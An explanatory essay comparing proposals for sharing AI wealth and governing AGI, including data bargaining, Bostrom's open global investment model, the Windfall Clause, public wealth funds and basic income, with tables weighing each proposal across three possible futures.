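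Suppose a developer would gain $100 million by training a model on the archives of 50 newspapers that mostly cover the same events. Because it could do without any one of them, it might offer each paper $100,000, or $5 million in total. If the papers negotiated together, the developer would lose the $100 million by refusing, so they could ask for far more. Competition law might treat such a group as a cartel, so Vincent and colleagues want governments to say clearly when joint bargaining is legal.

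Collective action has already brought in some money. Authors who sued Anthropic over pirated books won a settlement of $1.5 billion in 2025, or about $3,000 a book. But buyers can easily leave. After Australia passed a law in 2021 that could force technology companies to negotiate with news publishers, Google and Facebook signed deals, but in 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, said it would not renew them. An AI developer could also stop paying for data if its models learned mainly by practising on tasks or from text that other models wrote. Large payments for data would hurt small and public developers most.

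*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing what developers get paid for. An AI system would buy services for a large group of consumers and pay each AI supplier according to how much its service had improved the consumers' lives, judged by their own values. A companion app would then earn nothing from a lonely user who talked to it for six hours a day and felt worse.

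Edelman and colleagues describe this approach as still mostly theoretical. Some companies already charge a fee for each customer query their AI resolves, but the business pays that fee, and a query may be counted as resolved when the customer has given up. Measuring whether someone's life has improved is much harder. Suppliers would learn to influence the measurement, and the buyer would know a great deal about its members.

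The idea would be easier to apply to the smallholders, because harvests can be weighed. If donors promised $5 for each of the 100 million farmers whose crop improved, a developer could recover its $500 million. Donors made a similar promise in 2009, committing $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, and manufacturers supplied them.

### Control first

If AGI-level capability will soon outweigh profit, correcting today's market matters less than making sure people can control advanced AI. Governments and companies would fund alignment research, test models for dangerous abilities, and slow development if safety work fell behind. Developers would pay for most of the testing, and their customers would wait longer for new models.

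Most governments have spent little on this. The UK's AI Security Institute started a fund for alignment research in 2025 with £15 million. In June, Amodei wrote that governments should be able to block or deter dangerous uses of AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its lead. The accusation has some merit, because a large developer can afford a licensing process that would ruin a small one.

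An AGI that follows instructions could still serve only its owner, so control alone does not make AI serve the common good. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* therefore pairs its proposals for control with a second set for sharing the gains. Proposals for owning and governing AGI address the further need to decide who gives the instructions.

### The Open Global Investment model

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests leaving AGI to companies but letting people and governments everywhere buy shares in them. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate safety and could stop a dangerous product. It would also promise not to seize the companies or impose confiscatory taxes on them. To make that promise credible, the companies might put some of their data centres abroad, or let a large enough group of countries switch them off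 if the host broke its promise.

Bostrom gives three reasons. People already understand property law, and it may be sturdier than an institution invented for AGI. Rich and powerful shareholders would have a personal reason to defend it. A rival country that could share in the profits might feel less need to race or sabotage the project.

He compares this model with three forms of public ownership.

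| Model | Who owns the project | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | Anyone who buys shares | Shareholders, within the host's rules | People without savings own nothing directly |
| National project | One government | That government | Leaves out everyone else in the world |
| Like CERN | Member countries | Member countries together | Slow to set up, and hard to protect from spies |
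| Like Intelsat, which built a global satellite network | Countries, in proportion to investment and use | Countries, with more votes for larger investors | Rivals can build their own, as the Soviet Union did |

Bostrom compares fairness using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. He guesses that the figure for share ownership worldwide is between 0.90 and 0.92. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's people, owned AGI equally and nobody else owned any, it would be about 0.96. Bostrom's open model therefore looks slightly fairer, but his figure is rough. The coefficient also doesn't show who gains. A cleaner in Ohio with no savings would do better if the American public owned AGI, while a Norwegian whose country's oil fund bought shares would do better under the open model.

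A few people can control a company even when its shares are widely held. In Bostrom's example, founders' shares carry 1,000 votes each and all other shares carry one, so founders with 1% of the shares would have about 91% of the votes. Anthropic's founders have similar control over their listed company. Owning shares also doesn't guarantee access to a company's AI. A foreign investor who held Anthropic shares in June would still have lost the use of Fable 5 when the Commerce Department issued its order.

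The host government's promise not to impose confiscatory taxes creates the biggest conflict with the common good. If AGI made its shareholders vastly richer, the government would have given up one of its main ways of helping everyone else. Bostrom answers that ordinary taxes would continue, and that governments and charities could buy shares for the poor. That would work best if they bought early, while shares were still affordable, but the poorest governments have the least money to invest. He intends the model only for the period before full superintelligence, and hopes better advice will be available by then.

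### Promises to share profits

If companies pursuing profit will build AGI, a simple safeguard is to have them promise now to share profits they don't yet expect. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues including Dafoe, proposes that a company sign a binding agreement to give away part of its profits if those profits ever reach a significant share of the world's total output.

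Suppose the clause took 20% of any profits above 1% of world output. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so the threshold would be $1.2 trillion. A company with $100 billion in annual profit would owe nothing, while one with $3 trillion would owe $360 billion, more than all rich countries together spend on foreign aid. Signing has a low expected cost because such profits are unlikely, and it might please staff and governments. OpenAI's cap on investors' returns worked on a similar principle until the company removed it.

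No leading developer is known to have signed the Windfall Clause, but Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a related plan in October. If shareholders agreed, the company would put 5% of its shares into a fund to benefit the public. The board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose 50% above a baseline. Anthropic was worth $2 trillion when it listed, and 5% of that is about $100 billion.

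According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*, the company had not yet disclosed the baseline or the thresholds, which greatly affect how much the fund receives. Suppose Anthropic's value rises to ten times the baseline. If each threshold is 50% higher than the one before, the company passes five and the fund's stake reaches 15%. If each threshold is higher by half of the original baseline, the company passes 18 and the stake reaches 41%. The board could also decide to add nothing.

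Anthropic owns the fund outright, so the public gains only when the fund gives something away. The fund's legal form lets it pay people directly, which an ordinary charity often cannot do. But it need not pay out 5% a year, as a private foundation must, and it can disclose less. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, said in Boston 25 News' *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* that the plan is more an intention to act later than an action now. A Windfall Clause that outsiders could enforce in court would be a stronger promise, though it would depend on courts still being able to make the company pay.

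### Public wealth funds

A government could own the shares itself. The Fulcrum reports that Norway's fund holds $2.1 trillion and now gives the national budget more than oil profits do. Alaska's oil fund has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982.

In April OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund to give every American citizen a stake in AI's growth. The Trump administration discussed with OpenAI a plan for AI companies to donate shares voluntarily (Fortune, 2026). Industry sources guessed the donations would be between 1% and 5%. In *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, the critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) places OpenAI's wider policy proposals in the context of its coming share sale. Donating a small stake voluntarily might also help a company avoid being forced to give up a large one.

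Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a compulsory version in June. The largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50% of their stock, creating a fund worth about $7 trillion, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Paying out 5% a year would give each American a little over $1,000. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to block harmful decisions. Fortune reports that Altman told Sanders he wanted the public to own shares in AI companies but could not support 50%.

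Existing shareholders, including pension savers, would pay for Sanders's fund. They might also invest less in future if they feared a second tax. The money would go only to Americans, although people around the world wrote the text used to train the models.

Unlike Norway's fund, which spreads its money across thousands of foreign companies, this one would depend almost entirely on AI. Futurism criticises OpenAI's plan for tying people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. That dependence could also work as insurance, because the fund would grow if AI replaced workers and wages fell. If AI fell short of expectations, the fund would shrink, but most people would keep their jobs.

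Even a small stake could be enough in the second case. In the simple economy of 100 workers and 9,900 machines, each person earned $40,000. A public fund that owned 5% of the machines would pay each person another $198,000 a year. But the fund would have to own a share of all the machines, because a stake in AI developers alone would miss profits that went to chip makers, landowners or the companies that use AI.

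The serious objection to public stakes is that they weaken the regulator. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help it grow. The Commerce Department might have hesitated to shut down Fable 5 if doing so had reduced the value of a public fund. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a count by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, and says Congress did not approve the purchases. Fortune adds that the income from such shares has no set public purpose. An independent fund without voting rights would reduce the conflict of interest but give up the influence over AI that Sanders wants.

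### Income not tied to work

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* reports that Amodei thinks it could become necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. He would fund it by taxing AI companies or raising taxes on capital gains. Musk has called for a "universal high income", and Altman has suggested giving people free access to AI computing instead of cash.

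AI companies could not pay for a basic income today. Giving $1,000 a month to about 340 million Americans would cost about $4.1 trillion a year. Anthropic and OpenAI together have annual sales of roughly $120 billion, which would cover about $350 a person per year. A basic income before AGI would therefore need much higher taxes on everyone else. After AGI, the same payment might be a small share of economic output.

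Anthropic matches its policy ideas to the amount of disruption. It lists training and faster building permits for nearly any future. If many people lose jobs or pay, it adds more support for displaced workers and perhaps taxes on automation. Waiting for evidence of those losses avoids paying for a crisis that may not come. But in Korinek and Suh's faster scenario, wages collapse after about three years, and a new tax can take that long to pass.

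People worry that a basic income would discourage work. In an experiment that Altman helped to fund, 1,000 Americans with low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. Eva Vivalt and colleagues found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that the recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than similar people who received $50 a month. That reduction is modest now, and it would hardly matter if machines did most of the work.

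After AGI, the intelligence curse would be a bigger problem, because a government that no longer needed its people could cut their payments. People who owned shares they could sell or vote would be in a somewhat stronger position, as long as the law still protected their ownership.

### The proposals in three futures

The table compares the proposals across three futures. In the third, prices and property no longer decide who gets what, because whoever controls an AGI can ignore them.

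| Proposal | No AGI soon | AGI under human control, markets intact | AGI that ends the market order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal taxes on people and machines | Helps, by preventing wasteful automation | Helps a little, by replacing lost taxes on wages | No effect |
| Workers' voice | Helps | Weak, because employers need few staff | No effect |
| Public AI for neglected uses | Helps people who cannot pay | Helps | Helps only if the controller allows it |
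| Publishing the weights of the best models | Helps, with some misuse | Spreads both the gains and the dangers | Could spread power or cause a disaster |
| Caps on energy and computing | Mixed, with less pollution but fewer services | Helps keep energy affordable for people | No effect unless the controller obeys |
| Job guarantee | Helps | Helps, if people value the work | Depends on the controller |
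| Bargaining over data | Helps creators, hurts small developers | Little effect | No effect |
| Paying AI suppliers for results | Helps where results are easy to measure | Helps in the same cases | No effect |
| Control first | Can harm, by delaying products and protecting leaders | Necessary | Decides the outcome, for good or ill |
| Open global investment | Little effect | Helps shareholders, harms others if it prevents taxes | Shares may become worthless |
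| Windfall Clause | No effect and almost no cost | Helps greatly if courts enforce it | No effect |
| Public wealth fund | Pays a small dividend, may weaken regulators | Helps greatly | Helps only if its votes still count |
| Basic income from AI taxes | AI earns too little to pay for it | Helps greatly | Depends on the controller |

Public AI for neglected uses and public wealth funds do well in both of the first two futures. Equal taxes do too, though their benefit shrinks as machines become much cheaper than people. A Windfall Clause is also a good bet, because it costs almost nothing if AGI never comes.

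Whether some proposals help or harm depends on how AI develops. Strict licensing could prevent a catastrophe if AGI is near, but if AI remains an ordinary technology, it would mainly raise prices and protect the largest companies from competition. Publishing model weights is useful today but becomes more dangerous as models improve. Licensing could apply only to models that test above a set level of capability, which would exempt most of today's downloadable models. That depends on tests that detect danger before release, and on developers in every major country submitting to them.

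Bostrom's model and a large public fund are hard to combine, because a government cannot credibly promise never to take shares and then take half of them. It could take a modest stake first and then promise to take no more. For people outside the host country, whether anyone buys shares for them matters more than the order of these steps.

Almost no measure that deals only with money helps in the last column. Voting shares could matter there if the public's representatives used them before the company built AGI, for instance to insist on outside control of the system. Under Sanders's bill, one president might have nominated all seven of those representatives, so their votes could restrain the company but could also give a president a way to direct it.
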